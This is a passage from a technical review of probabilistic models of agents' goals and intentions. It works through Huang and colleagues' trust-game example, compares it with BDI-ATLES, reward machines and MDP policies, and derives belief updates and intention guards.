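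The intention strategy in the example is pure, because after each history Bob adopts one intention for certain. Huang and colleagues don't require pure strategies, but they believe, without offering evidence, that such strategies resemble human thinking more closely. They also point out that cognitive strategies aren't computable in general, since they have to cover infinitely many histories. Writing out Bob's strategy by hand works for a single round, but a longer game needs rules that generate his intentions from his beliefs.

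### One path through the game

A path in the extended model can contain temporal and cognitive transitions. In a temporal transition, the agents act and the physical situation may change. In a cognitive transition, one agent replaces its goal set or its intention, and the rest of the state stays the same. The two can occur in any order, but Huang and colleagues' basic idea is that agents think before they act, so a cognitive transition precedes each temporal one.

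The extended game tree has more than 30 states, compared with five in the original. The following path leads to an even split of the money. The symbol ⊥ marks a silent action in the first two entries and an undecided goal or intention in the other four.

| State | Full description | What has just happened |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥) | the game starts |
| s2 | (⊥, ⊥, {active}, ⊥, active, ⊥) | Alice becomes active |
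| s5 | (⊥, ⊥, {active}, {investor}, active, ⊥) | Bob becomes an investor |
| s12 | (invest, ⊥, {active}, {investor}, active, ⊥) | Alice invests |
| s19 | (invest, ⊥, {active}, {investor}, active, share) | Bob decides to share |
| s32 | (⊥, share, {active}, {investor}, active, share) | Bob shares |

Huang and colleagues simplify the step from s0 to s2 to a single transition because Alice's intention always matches her goal in this game. Under their definition, a goal change does not change the intention, so a strict version would have one transition for Alice's goal and another for her intention.

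The last three steps have probabilities 0.9, 1 and 1, so this path has probability 0.9 if Alice is active and Bob is an investor. If Alice is passive, the corresponding path has probability 0.3. If Bob is an opportunist, he shares with probability 0, whatever Alice's goal is.

The example gives no probabilities for the first two steps. Huang and colleagues treat goals here as attitudes the players already have, and they concede that having players choose their goals at the start of a game may seem unnatural. A more realistic model would have several initial states, one for each combination of goals. In either model, one can't yet calculate the overall probability that Bob shares, because it depends on how likely he is to be an investor.

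### What this way of recording minds leaves out

An agent in this model can have several goals but only one intention, whereas most people have many intentions at once. A patient might intend to have a tooth filled on Tuesday and to visit her sister on Saturday. In the model, she has one intention, whose strategy covers both. If she cancels the visit, she adopts a new intention with a new strategy. The two strategies agree about Tuesday, but the state doesn't record that she kept one plan and dropped the other. The number of intentions the modeller needs also doubles with each independent plan she might or might not have, so ten plans require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 intentions.

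An agent with only one intention can't have inconsistent intentions, which BDI logics need axioms to exclude. Goals can be inconsistent, so an agent could be both an investor and an opportunist. The modeller can exclude this with the legal goal function. In the trust game, for example, Alice's legal goal sets are {active} and {passive}, so she always has exactly one of these goals.

The lack of a consistency requirement is less surprising given that goals in this model are only labels. In a BDI logic, an agent has the goal *that φ*, where φ is a statement that can be true or false. *Investor* isn't a statement, so nothing in the model determines whether Bob has achieved this goal or whether it conflicts with another. The label gets its meaning only from its role in his cognitive strategy, so swapping the names "investor" and "opportunist" throughout the model would leave every probability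 the same.

Because intentions are paired with action strategies, a Bob who shares out of kindness and a Bob who shares to attract future investments have the same intention, and only their goals can differ. The pairing also makes weakness of will impossible. If Bob intends to share and then keeps the money, he must have changed his intention first, because intending to share means being committed to the strategy of sharing.

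Alice's intentions fit this picture less well. When she is active, she withholds her money one time in ten without changing her mind. Her intention therefore looks more like an inclination than an intention to invest in the ordinary sense. Calling it a commitment makes sense only if she is committed to a lottery between investing and withholding.

Finally, a goal change does not by itself change the agent's intention. Suppose Bob intends to share the money because he is an investor, and then becomes an opportunist. He still intends to share it until a further transition changes his intention. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be counterintuitive, and recommend that the modeller represent such a case as a goal change followed by an intention change. The separation is useful because people sometimes carry on with a plan after losing their reason for it. But the model doesn't force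 Bob to reconsider before he acts, so if the modeller leaves out the intention change, he will share the money even though he is now an opportunist.

### A family of ordinary games

Huang and colleagues suggest picturing the whole model as a collection of ordinary stochastic multiplayer games, called *induced* games, one for each configuration of the agents' mental states. The games share the same states, actions and transitions, but the agents behave differently from game to game because their intentions differ.

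We can think of each induced game as a copy of the five-state trust game. In one copy, Alice is active and Bob is an investor who intends to share. In another, the only difference is that Bob intends to keep the money. When Alice invests, play moves to a new physical situation within the same copy. If Bob then changes his mind, play moves to the other copy, where Alice's money is still invested.

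The number of copies depends on which combinations of goals and intentions the modeller allows. In the example, Alice has two possible goals and an intention that matches her goal, while Bob has two goals and two intentions. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 copies, or 40 states. If each player could have any set of goals with any intention, each would have 4 × 2 = 8 cognitive states, giving 64 copies and 320 states. Huang and colleagues often require the second kind of model, in which an agent can change to any goal set or intention from any state, so the model must include states that ordinary play might never reach.

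With this picture, standard techniques apply within each copy. To evaluate a temporal formula, Huang and colleagues assume that every agent keeps its current goals and intention from then on, so play stays in one copy. Suppose Alice and Bob play repeatedly, and Bob intends to keep the money this round but is certain to decide to share in the next. The formula for "Bob eventually shares" gets probability 0, because it describes what would happen if he never changed his mind. To account for his change of mind, the formula needs an additional operator that refers to it.

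This approach also does not specify when agents change their minds. Bob's cognitive strategy gives the probability that he adopts each intention if he reconsiders, but not the probability that he reconsiders before acting. In the trust game, the modeller settles this by fixing the order of the steps. Without a fixed order, the model does not determine, for example, how likely Bob is to have second thoughts.

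### Goals that select plans

Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, also add goals to the state, but they derive an agent's behaviour from its plans. They wanted to verify BDI programs, which typically choose actions from a library of plans written by a programmer. Their logic, BDI-ATLES, extends the coalition operator of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to express what a group can force if certain agents have particular goals and act only on particular plans.

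Each plan has a condition, an action and a purpose. For example, a robot that collects gold might have the plan "if I am at the depot and holding gold, drop it, so that the gold is at the depot". A plan is *applicable* if its condition is true and its purpose logically implies one of the agent's current goals. At each step, the agent must carry out an applicable plan, choosing freely if there are several. If there are none, it stands still.

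To check a formula, Yadav and Sardina's algorithm extends each physical state q to a tuple (q, g₁, …, g_k), where g_i is the set of goals that agent i has yet to achieve. After each joint action, the physical state changes as in the original model, and every agent drops any goal that has become true. No agent can have a goal that is already true, and agents never acquire new goals. Physical transitions and goal updates are both deterministic.

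Their example has three locations in a row, A, B and C, with a depot at B and gold at C. One miner starts at B and its opponent at A. The miner can win by moving right, picking up the gold, moving left and dropping it, but only if it has plans for all four steps. Without a plan for picking up gold, the miner may lose, even though picking it up is still physically possible.

This example doesn't quite fit the definition of an applicable plan. The miner's goal is for both the gold and itself to be at the depot, but the purpose of its plan for picking up gold is only for the gold to be there, which doesn't imply the whole goal. Under a literal reading of the definition, the plan is never applicable, so the miner never picks up the gold. Giving every plan the full winning condition as its purpose would fix this. Huang and colleagues' model couldn't contain this kind of mistake, because its goals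 are labels and nothing has to follow from them.

Yadav and Sardina also state that giving the members of a group more plans or goals never reduces what the group can force. This is false under their definitions, because an agent may stand still only if it has no applicable plan. A miner with no plans can make sure it stays at the depot forever. If we give it an applicable plan for leaving, it has to leave.

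### The trust game in both models

To compare the two approaches, we can rewrite the trust game in BDI-ATLES by giving Bob two plans:

- If Alice has invested, share, so that both players have the same amount.
- If Alice has invested, keep the money, so that Bob is richer than Alice.

If Bob's only goal is for him and Alice to have the same amount, he has to share, so Alice can guarantee herself 20 dollars by investing. If his only goal is to be richer, he has to keep the money. If he has both goals, he can do either, and Alice can't guarantee anything above the 10 dollars she gets by withholding. BDI-ATLES can express all three results using one physical model, because the formula specifies Bob's goals and plans. A programmer can therefore ask what would happen if Bob had a different goal or lacked a plan, without building a new model.

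Huang and colleagues' model can't be used to answer these questions in the same way. Goals in the model don't refer to physical facts, so a goal can't disappear because the agent has achieved it. The modeller also has to supply an action strategy for each intention, instead of deriving it from a plan library. Yadav and Sardina argue that listing by hand all the strategies compatible with an agent's goals and plans would be extremely laborious, even for small problems. Huang and colleagues' logic also lacks the coalition operator.

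BDI-ATLES, however, has no entry for an intention. If Bob has both goals, the state after Alice invests is the same whether he has decided to share the money or keep it. Huang and colleagues' model solves this problem. Yadav and Sardina also consider a version in which agents rank their goals. If Bob ranks being richer first, he must keep the money, but this follows from his ranking, not from a decision recorded in the state. BDI-ATLES also does not represent commitment over time. Each plan is a single action, so an agent with several applicable plans chooses again at every step and may abandon a course of action halfway through.

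BDI-ATLES also can't represent most changes of mind. An agent's goals can only disappear as it achieves them, so an investor can't become an opportunist. Yadav and Sardina allow for goals that return, such as a Mars robot's goal of keeping its fuel above a certain level, which becomes active whenever the fuel drops too low. But the physical state determines which of these goals are active, so they add no new states to the model.

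A BDI-ATLES formula specifies Bob's initial goals, and the logic has no probabilities, so it can't express that Alice considers him twice as likely to be an investor as an opportunist. It can only express what she could achieve in each case. Huang and colleagues' model contains both Bobs as separate states that look the same to Alice, which makes it possible to assign probabilities to them.

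## How fixed mental states yield a Markov chain

Once Bob's intention is part of the state, the state after Alice invests can determine what he does next. Huang and colleagues require this of every agent through their *deterministic behaviour assumption*, under which an agent's cognitive state uniquely determines its next action. If this assumption holds and no agent changes its mind, the agents have no choices left to make, and the stochastic game becomes a Markov chain.

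### From an intention to a probability

Take any global state s in a game with n agents. The derivation has five steps:

1. The state contains each agent's intention, is_A(s).
2. Each intention comes with one action strategy.
3. The strategy is pure, so in s it names a single action, a_A(s).
4. The agents' actions together form a single joint action, a(s) = (a_1(s), …, a_n(s)).
5. For that joint action, the transition function gives a probability distribution over the next state.

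The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore

P(s, s′) = T(s, a(s))(s′).

The right-hand side depends only on s and s′, and for each s the probabilities add up to 1, which is all a Markov chain requires. Physical actions do not change the cognitive entries, so the agents have the same intentions in the next state and the same reasoning applies. Goals do not appear in the derivation because in this model they affect behaviour only through intentions.

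The strategies don't have to be pure. If an intention comes with a mixed strategy, several joint actions are possible in s, and we average over them:

P(s, s′) = Σ_a [∏_A σ_A(s)(a_A)] · T(s, a)(s′).

Here σ_A is the strategy that goes with A's intention in s, and a_A is A's part of the joint action a. The agents choose independently, so we multiply their probabilities. The transition probability again depends only on s and s′. A chain therefore requires intentions that fix the *probabilities* of actions. A pure strategy is the special case in which one action has probability 1.

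Without the assumption, an event has a range of possible probabilities, because its probability depends on which strategies the agents use. The assumption leaves only one strategy profile, so the event has a single probability.

Huang and colleagues write that, under their assumption, each state has a unique joint action, and T then gives the probability of each next state. In the same sentence, they confusingly say that the transition function "becomes deterministic", which would literally mean that every state has only one possible successor. Their 2017 version is clearer because they add that the next state is not unique.

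For example, suppose Bob intends to share, but his payment to Alice fails one time in twenty. The assumption determines Bob's action but not its result, so in the next state Alice has her money with probability 0.95 and the payment has failed with probability 0.05.

### Strategies that depend on the past

Step 3 hides a condition, because a pure strategy can name different actions in the same state after different histories.

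Suppose Alice and Bob play repeatedly, and Bob shares until Alice first withholds her money, then keeps everything from then on. When Alice invests in round three, the state records the last actions and everyone's goals and intentions, but not whether she withheld in round one. Bob's next action depends on this, so a(s) is undefined and the derivation fails.

Huang and colleagues' wording allows this problem. They first assume that the cognitive state determines the agent's next action, which rules out a Bob who bears grudges. They then restate the assumption as requiring only that the cognitive state induce a pure strategy, which allows him. Their conclusion that each state has a unique joint action follows only from the first version.

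The modeller can repair this by making strategies memoryless, or by storing their memory in the state. For Bob, the state needs only one extra entry, which records whether Alice has ever withheld. Alternatively, the modeller can represent Bob's grudge as a change of intention, by giving him two memoryless intentions, *share* and *keep*, and having him switch from *share* to *keep* when Alice withholds.

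### Four chains for the trust game

In the one-shot trust game, each of the four combinations of Alice's and Bob's intentions gives a chain over the five physical states. If p is the probability that Alice invests and b is the probability that Bob shares, the transitions are:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | s1 (Alice has withheld) | 1 − p |
| s0 (start) | s2 (Alice has invested) | p |
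| s2 (Alice has invested) | s3 (Bob has kept the money) | 1 − b |
| s2 (Alice has invested) | s4 (Bob has shared it) | b |

The game ends in s1, s3 or s4. A Markov chain has no last step, so we let each of these states lead back to itself with probability 1. This does not change who gets what.

Alice's intention sets p to 0.3 or 0.9, and Bob's sets b to 1 or 0. The probability that both end up with 20 dollars is p × b, so it is 0.3 or 0.9 if Bob intends to share and 0 if he intends to keep. We got the same numbers earlier by choosing the players' strategies from outside the game, but now the state itself determines which of the four chains applies. We can also treat the four as one chain with 20 states, five for each pair of intentions, with no transitions between these groups.

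To get an overall probability, we only need to specify how likely the game is to start in each group. For example, if all four groups are equally likely, the probability that both players end up with 20 dollars is (0.3 + 0.9 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.3.

As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the trust game does not satisfy the strict form of their assumption, because Alice's strategies are mixed. One could make them pure by giving her the intentions *invest* and *withhold* and letting an active Alice adopt *invest* with probability 0.9. Her choice of intention would then be random, but her intention would determine her action.

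In a single round, this doesn't change the outcome probabilities. Over two rounds, they depend on how long her intention lasts. If she forms a new one each round, she invests both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she forms one at the start and sticks to it, the probability is 0.9. We could not use data from one-shot games to determine which model is right.

### When agents change their minds

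So far, each agent has kept the same intention throughout. To let agents change intentions, the modeller has to specify how likely each change is and when it happens. Suppose the agents reconsider before every action, in line with Huang and colleagues' idea that thinking comes before acting.

We can write a global state as (x, m), where x is the physical situation and m is the *mental configuration*, meaning the goals and intentions of all the agents. Let κ(x, m)(m′) be the probability that the configuration changes from m to m′ (which may be the same as m). With pure strategies, the probability of a full step is

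P((x, m), (x′, m′)) = κ(x, m)(m′) · T(x, a(x, m′))(x′).

The agents arrive at m′, act on it, and chance determines the new physical situation. If the rule κ depends only on the present state, the process is a Markov chain on all pairs (x, m).

Suppose Alice always invests in a repeated game. Before each decision, Bob's intention switches from sharing to keeping with probability 0.1, and from keeping to sharing with probability 0.2. If he starts by intending to share, he shares in all of the first three rounds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. In the long run, he shares in two thirds of the rounds, because at that proportion he switches equally often in each direction (2/3 × 0.1 = 1/3 × 0.2). If we had assumed that his initial intention stayed fixed, we would have calculated that he always shares.

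Huang and colleagues' cognitive strategies are more general, because they take the whole history as input. With such a rule, the present pair (x, m) may not be enough to predict the next one. How much the state must also record depends on the rule:

| Bob's rule for forming an intention | Extra information the state needs |
|---|---|
| Share if he is an investor | none |
| Share if Alice invested in the previous round | whether she did |
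| Share until Alice has withheld three times | a count from 0 to 3 |
| Share if Alice has invested more often than she has withheld | a count with no upper limit |

For the last rule, the chain has infinitely many states if the game can go on forever.

Treating whole histories as states, as described earlier, gives a Markov chain for any rule. From a history ρ, the chain moves to ρ extended by one more state, with the probability that the rules give after ρ. But histories only get longer, so the chain never returns to a state, and we could not use it to find Bob's long-run frequency by balancing the flow between two states, as we did above. If the game has no last round, the chain also has infinitely many states.

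Huang and colleagues need this generality because in their example Bob bases his decisions on his beliefs about Alice, which can change with every action he observes. If the agents' mental states never change, the generality is unnecessary, and existing model-checking algorithms for Markov chains apply.

### The number of states

Including agents' cognitive states in the chain's states makes the chain much larger, even when it is finite. An agent with g possible goals can have any of 2^g sets of goals. If it also has k possible intentions, it has up to 2^g × k cognitive states.

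With three goals and three intentions, each agent has 8 × 3 = 24 cognitive states. Two such agents have up to 24² = 576 mental configurations for each physical state, so a model with 1,000 physical states grows to as many as 576,000 states. A third agent would raise the number of configurations per physical state to as many as 13,824.

The modeller can reduce these numbers by restricting the mental states agents can have. If each agent has exactly one goal at a time, it has 3 × 3 = 9 cognitive states, and two agents have 81 configurations. If goals never change during a run, the 576 configurations split into 64 groups of nine, one for each combination of goal sets, and we can analyse each group separately. Adding memory increases the number of states, and the single entry for Bob's grudge, for example, can double it.

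### What an intention adds to a policy

A model does not always need to store an agent's intention. In a Markov decision process, a strategy, usually called a *policy*, already specifies what to do. If the physical state determines an agent's intention, deleting the stored intention leaves the physical behaviour unchanged. A stored intention makes a difference only if an agent can be in the same physical state with different intentions that lead to different actions.

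A robot has to visit room A and then room B, which are at opposite ends of a corridor. It starts in the middle, and entering B first counts as failure. If the state records only the robot's location, a pure memoryless policy must assign a single direction to the corridor. The robot then either goes back and forth between A and the corridor forever or enters B first and fails.

Randomising helps a little. If the robot heads for A with probability 0.9 each time it is in the corridor, it enters A first with probability 0.9. After that, it turns towards B with probability only 0.1 on each return to the corridor, so it needs ten returns on average. With one extra entry that records which room comes next, the robot always succeeds and returns to the corridor only once.

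Researchers in formal verification add this entry systematically. They describe the task with a finite automaton that tracks progress. Here its states could be "A not yet visited", "A visited", "finished" and "failed". They then form the *product* of the decision process and the automaton. Each product state pairs a location with an automaton state, so three locations give 3 × 4 = 12 product states.

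*Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) defines the transition probabilities of such a product. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is the ordinary probability of moving from s to s′ if the automaton can go from u to u′ when it reads the label of s, and zero otherwise. The automaton therefore doesn't affect how the robot moves. For tasks with discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, the best policy on the product is memoryless. On the original process, this policy becomes one with finite memory.

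*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. A reward machine is a finite automaton that also determines the rewards. In one example, an agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u0 and moves to u1 when the agent picks up the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, it receives a reward of 1. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the episode ends with no reward.

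Reaching the office thus earns 1 if the agent has the coffee and nothing otherwise, and the agent's location does not show whether it has the coffee. The reward is Markovian only if the state includes the location and the machine's state. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) describes a related task in the same office, patrolling rooms A, B, C and D in order, which is a longer version of the corridor problem.

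Reward machines have the same limit as Bob's memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a finite machine can only distinguish histories by patterns that a finite automaton recognises, so it cannot count how many times the agent has reached a state. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an ordinary reward machine also cannot represent noisy rewards, because it outputs fixed numbers, even though it stores enough of the past to make a reward Markovian.

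The automaton's state records what has happened in the physical world and changes only when something else happens there. It is therefore not an intention, even though a robot in the state "A visited" is on its way to B. Unlike the robot in the corridor, Bob can change his mind without any physical event. After Alice invests, the physical history is the same whether Bob intends to share or keep, so no automaton that reads only physical events can distinguish the two cases.

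Recording Bob's intention does not let the model describe any new physical behaviour. Suppose Bob is equally likely to start with either intention and keeps it throughout a repeated game. We could replace his intention with a rule based only on his past actions: the first time Alice invests, he shares with probability 0.5, and after that he repeats whatever he did before. Every sequence of actions would have the same probability as before. Storing the intention lets us use a rule about the present state instead of one about histories, and it lets a formula refer to Bob's plan before he has acted on it.

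### Plans and policies

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, study how to translate between policies and the intentions of a BDI agent. They use "intention" for a state the agent has committed to bringing about. The agent makes an *intention-plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that leads from its present state to the intended one. Unlike a policy, which gives an action for every state, the plan gives actions only for the states the agent expects to pass through.

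To get a plan from a policy, one follows the policy from the present state, as if each action had its most likely outcome, until the value of the states stops rising. The state where the value stops rising becomes the intention, and the actions leading to it become the plan.

To get a policy from a plan, Simari and Parsons assign rising values to the states along the plan's route. For example, the three states of a short route get the values 1, 2 and 3, and all other states get 0. Value iteration, a standard algorithm for solving decision processes, then spreads these values to neighbouring states, so an agent that has slipped off the route can use them to return. The agent can use the policy from the start, when it covers only the route, and the policy improves as the algorithm reaches more states.

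Simari and Parsons also argue that the plans of an ideal BDI agent always agree with an optimal policy along the planned route, even if actions have random outcomes. An ideal agent chooses its intentions and plans to maximise expected utility.

This depends on how the agent evaluates a plan. For example, a robot can take a lift or the stairs. The lift stops at the first or second floor with equal probability, and each floor has a different route that is certain to reach the goal. The stairs lead to a door that is open 80 percent of the time. The optimal policy is to take the lift and then follow the route for the floor where it stops, which always works. A fixed plan that begins with the lift has to specify one route in advance, so it works only half the time. An agent that judges plans by their chance of success would therefore take the stairs.

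The claim is correct if the agent accounts for being able to replan after leaving the lift, but then it has to consider what it would do in every state it might reach, which is most of the work of finding a policy. Simari and Parsons recognise the related difficulty that a BDI agent has to choose the best intention before it has worked out what achieving it would require.

They describe a policy derived from a BDI agent's plans as only a "snapshot" of the agent's state. If the agent switches to another intention, the policy may no longer describe the agent's behavior. This is their most useful point for understanding Huang and colleagues' model. In the trust game, each of the four chains is such a snapshot, and which one applies depends on the intentions in the state.

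One can combine all of an agent's intentions into a single policy by working out what it would intend, and then do, in every state. Simari and Parsons note that this takes at least as much work as solving the decision process directly. It also assumes that the agent always forms the same intention in the same state. This holds for the robot in the corridor only if the state includes its progress, and it does not hold for Bob if the state is purely physical.

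Intentions can nevertheless save an agent a lot of computation. Simari and Parsons, in *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, compared BDI agents with agents that follow MDP policies on Tileworld, a simulated grid that researchers had already used to study commitment. The policy agents did consistently better in small worlds, but not in worlds too large for an exact solution. A BDI agent can cope with a large world because it ignores most of it while carrying out a plan. Analysing the system from outside, however, takes more computation, because every intention the agent might have adds states to check.

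### Whether the assumption suits people

Huang and colleagues want their model to cover people as well as robots. The deterministic behaviour assumption is plausible for a robot whose program looks up its current plan and carries out the next step, if the state contains everything the program reads. It is less plausible for people, because someone who intends to share the money may hesitate, get distracted or press the wrong button.

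Huang and colleagues reply that the assumption can be relaxed. They write that strategies don't have to be pure and that their results adapt easily to mixed ones, as the trust game illustrates. In the 2017 version, they say that they made the assumption to simplify the presentation and that the framework can also allow agents to choose their strategies.

With mixed strategies, the system is still a Markov chain, as the second formula for P(s, s′) shows. But if agents are free to choose their strategies, the system is a game again, and most questions about probability have a range of answers instead of one.

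Mixed strategies also require stronger assumptions than they seem to. An active Alice must invest with probability 0.9 whenever she is in the same global state, and her lapses must be independent. In a repeated game, she should withhold twice in a row about one time in a hundred if her intention stays the same. If she withholds when she is tired, and her tiredness lasts several rounds, consecutive lapses will be more common. The modeller would then have to add tiredness to the state, and could detect that something was missing with enough data.

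The strict version of the assumption is harder to test, because the modeller can explain any surprising action by saying the agent's intention changed just before it. Others can't observe an agent's intentions, so no record of its actions could contradict the assumption as long as the model allows an intention that could produce each action.

The assumption alone does not predict how people behave. Prediction also requires a rule for when and why people change their intentions, and Huang and colleagues illustrate their rule with a worked example, not data from people. They suggest that sensors designed to measure a person's trust could one day help validate the model.

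## Beliefs about other agents' goals, and how they change intentions

Bob can't see Alice's goals, so his intention in the trust game depends on how likely he thinks it is that she is active. In the original five-state game, both players always know the whole state. Once the state also records goals and intentions, part of it is hidden from each player, even though every physical move is still public.

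### What an agent can observe

Huang and colleagues give each agent A an observation function, obs_A, which maps every global state to what A observes there. In the trust game, each player's function leaves out the other player's goals and intention and keeps the other four entries of the state. Observations are deterministic, so modelling an unreliable sensor would require adding its reading to the state and letting chance determine that reading.

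The observation of a history is the sequence of observations along it. Agents have *perfect recall*, meaning they remember everything they have observed and how many steps have passed. Perfect recall matters even in a single round. After Bob shares, the entry for Alice's last action is ⊥ again, so the final state no longer shows that she invested, but both players remember it.

Huang and colleagues also assume that agents can tell what kind of step has just occurred. If Bob changes his intention, Alice knows that he has changed it but not what he now intends. They need this assumption so that all the histories an agent cannot tell apart belong to the same probability space. It causes no problem in the trust game, where the order of steps is fixed and Alice knows when Bob makes up his mind. It is less realistic in general, because people often change their minds without anyone noticing.

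### Preference functions

To form beliefs about hidden goals, an agent needs some initial expectations. Huang and colleagues supply these through *preference functions*. Despite the name, a preference function has nothing to do with what an agent wants. It is one agent's probability distribution over the goals or intentions that another agent will adopt in a given state. In the trust game, the players have these expectations:

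| Who expects it | What it is about | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Alice's goal | active 2/3, passive 1/3 |
| Alice | Bob's goal | investor 1/2, opportunist 1/2 |
| Alice | Bob's intention if he is an investor | share 3/4, keep 1/4 |
| Alice | Bob's intention if he is an opportunist | share 0, keep 1 |

A preference function can give positive probability only to legal changes. It must also give the same probabilities in states that the other agent can't tell apart. For example, Bob can't tell whether Alice is active or passive, so she must expect the same of him in both cases.

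Each agent can now assign a probability to a whole history by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. For physical steps, all agents use the same probabilities, which come from the action strategies and the transition function. For another agent's change of mind, each agent uses its own preference functions. An agent gives its own changes of mind probability 1, because it knows what they were. Alice and Bob can therefore disagree about how likely a history is, but only because they have different expectations about each other's minds.

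### Bob's belief after Alice moves

An agent's belief is a conditional probability. Suppose A has observed the sequence o, and let class(o) be the set of all histories that would have looked the same to A. A's belief that the actual history is ρ is

be_A(o)(ρ) = Pr_A(ρ) / Σ_{ρ′ ∈ class(o)} Pr_A(ρ′),

where Pr_A(ρ) is the probability A assigns to ρ. In other words, A discards every history that conflicts with its observations and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

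After Alice invests, two histories look the same to Bob, one in which she is active and one in which she is passive.

| Alice's goal | Bob's prior | Probability that she invests | Product | Bob's belief after she invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | 2/3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7 |
| passive | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7 |

Her investment raises his belief that she is active from about 0.67 to 0.86. If she had not invested, the products would have been 2/3 × 0.1 = 2/30 and 1/3 × 0.7 = 7/30, and his belief would have fallen to 2/9, or about 0.22. The result is the same whether Bob is an investor or an opportunist, since his goal does not affect what Alice does.

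The calculation is easier to repeat with odds. Bob starts with odds of 2 to 1 that Alice is active. An active Alice is three times as likely to invest as a passive one (0.9 / 0.3), so each investment multiplies the odds by 3. A passive Alice is seven times as likely to withhold, so each refusal divides the odds by 7.

The preprint of Huang and colleagues' paper has errors in some of these numbers. One example gives Bob's initial belief that Alice is passive as 1/2, but it should be 1/3, since his belief that she is active is 2/3. A later example swaps the two priors and then leaves Bob's belief unchanged after Alice invests. The unchanged belief seems to come from the general formula used there to update beliefs after a physical action. The formula includes the probability of the next state given the action, but not the probability that Alice would choose that action. Once Alice has invested,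 the next physical situation is the same whatever her goal is, so under this formula Bob learns nothing from her decision.

### Intentions that depend on beliefs

We can now state the rule by which Bob forms his intention. Huang and colleagues attach a condition, called a *guard*, to each combination of an intention and a set of goals. The agent adopts the intention if it has those goals and the condition is true. Sets of goals can have guards too. Bob's guards in the trust game are:

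| Bob's goal | He intends to share if | He intends to keep if |
|---|---|---|
| investor | his belief that Alice is active exceeds 0.7 | his belief that Alice is active does not exceed 0.7 |
| opportunist | never | always |

If an investor had to form his intention before Alice moved, he would intend to keep the money, because his prior of 2/3 is just below the threshold. Her investment raises his belief to 6/7, so he intends to share. The errors in the preprint would reverse this, because with the priors swapped and no update, his belief would be 1/3. Even with the correct priors but no update, it would stay at 2/3 and he would keep the money.

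The guard makes more difference in a repeated game than in a single round, where an investor always passes the test. Suppose Alice's goal never changes and Bob updates his belief after each of her moves:

| Alice's moves so far | Odds that she is active | Bob's belief | An investor intends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 : 1 | 0.67 | keep |
| invests | 6 : 1 | 0.86 | share |
| withholds | 2 : 7 | 0.22 | keep |
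| withholds, invests | 6 : 7 | 0.46 | keep |
| withholds, invests, invests | 18 : 7 | 0.72 | share |

After one refusal, Alice has to invest twice before Bob will share. This rule follows from the single threshold of 0.7, so it doesn't have to be written into the model. Deriving intentions this way addresses the problem that one can't list Bob's intention by hand for every history of a long game. Huang and colleagues call the method *pro-attitude synthesis*, where "pro-attitudes" means goals and intentions.

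A guard can also return a number instead of true or false, such as the strength of a belief. The general rule covers both cases. For a history ρ and an intention x, let eval(x, y)(ρ) be the value of the guard, where y is the agent's present set of goals. The value is 1 if the guard is true and 0 if it is false, and it is also 0 if the model does not allow the agent to adopt x. The probability that the agent adopts x is

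π(ρ)(x) = eval(x, y)(ρ) / Σ_{x′} eval(x′, y)(ρ),

where the sum covers all legal intentions. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1. If Bob's guard for *share* were his belief that Alice is active and his guard for *keep* were his belief that she is passive, he would share with probability 6/7 after she invested. If the guard for *keep* were simply "always", its value would be 1, and he would share with probability (6/7) / (6/7 + 1) = 6/13. The modeller thus has to choose the guards together, because the effect of one depends on the values of the others. At least one of them must also be positive after every history, since otherwise the formula divides zero by zero.

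Belief conditions in the guards also can't contain temporal operators, so Bob's intention can depend on whether he believes that Alice *is* active, but not on whether he believes that she *will* invest next time. People often base decisions on the second kind of belief. Someone who shares to attract future investments cares about what Alice will do, and her goal is only a proxy for that.

### Subjective and actual probabilities

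The probability that both players end up with 20 dollars now depends on who calculates it. Alice doesn't know whether Bob is an investor, and if he is, she gives him only a 3/4 chance of sharing. If she is active, she therefore calculates

1/2 × 0.9 × 3/4 = 27/80 ≈ 0.34.

Suppose Bob is in fact an investor half the time and follows his guard. An investor whose partner has just invested always shares, so the true probability is 1/2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45. Alice is right about how often Bob is an investor, and she knows how likely she is to invest. Her estimate is too low only because it uses a factor of 3/4 instead of 1.

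| Who calculates | Probability that both get 20 dollars |
|---|---|
| Alice, if she is passive | 9/80 ≈ 0.11 |
| Alice, if she is active | 27/80 ≈ 0.34 |
| Bob, if he is an investor | 0.7 |
| Bob, if he is an opportunist | 0 |
| An observer who knows that Alice is active, Bob's guard and that half of all Bobs are investors | 0.45 |
| An observer who also knows that this Bob is an investor | 0.9 |

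The investor's figure of 0.7 differs from the last observer's 0.9 because he doesn't know whether Alice is active. He averages over both possibilities: 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. If two thirds of the people he plays with are active, then over many games both players will get 20 dollars about 70 percent of the time, so he hasn't made a mistake, even though he lacks information about this particular Alice. Alice's figure of 0.34 is mistaken, because over many games the outcome would occur more often than she expects.

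Huang and colleagues point out a similar gap after Alice has invested. She then believes Bob will share with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, whereas the probability calculated from his actual intention strategy is 1/2. They attribute the difference to her inaccurate prior knowledge.

They also offer a way to close it. Alice can have guards of her own about Bob, which express how she expects him to form his intentions. The model multiplies each probability in her preference function by the value of the corresponding guard and then rescales. Suppose she knows Bob's rule. After investing, she can work out that he now believes with probability 6/7 that she is active, so an investor's guard for *share* is true and his guard for *keep* is false. Her estimate that an investor will share becomes

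(3/4 × 1) / (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0) = 1,

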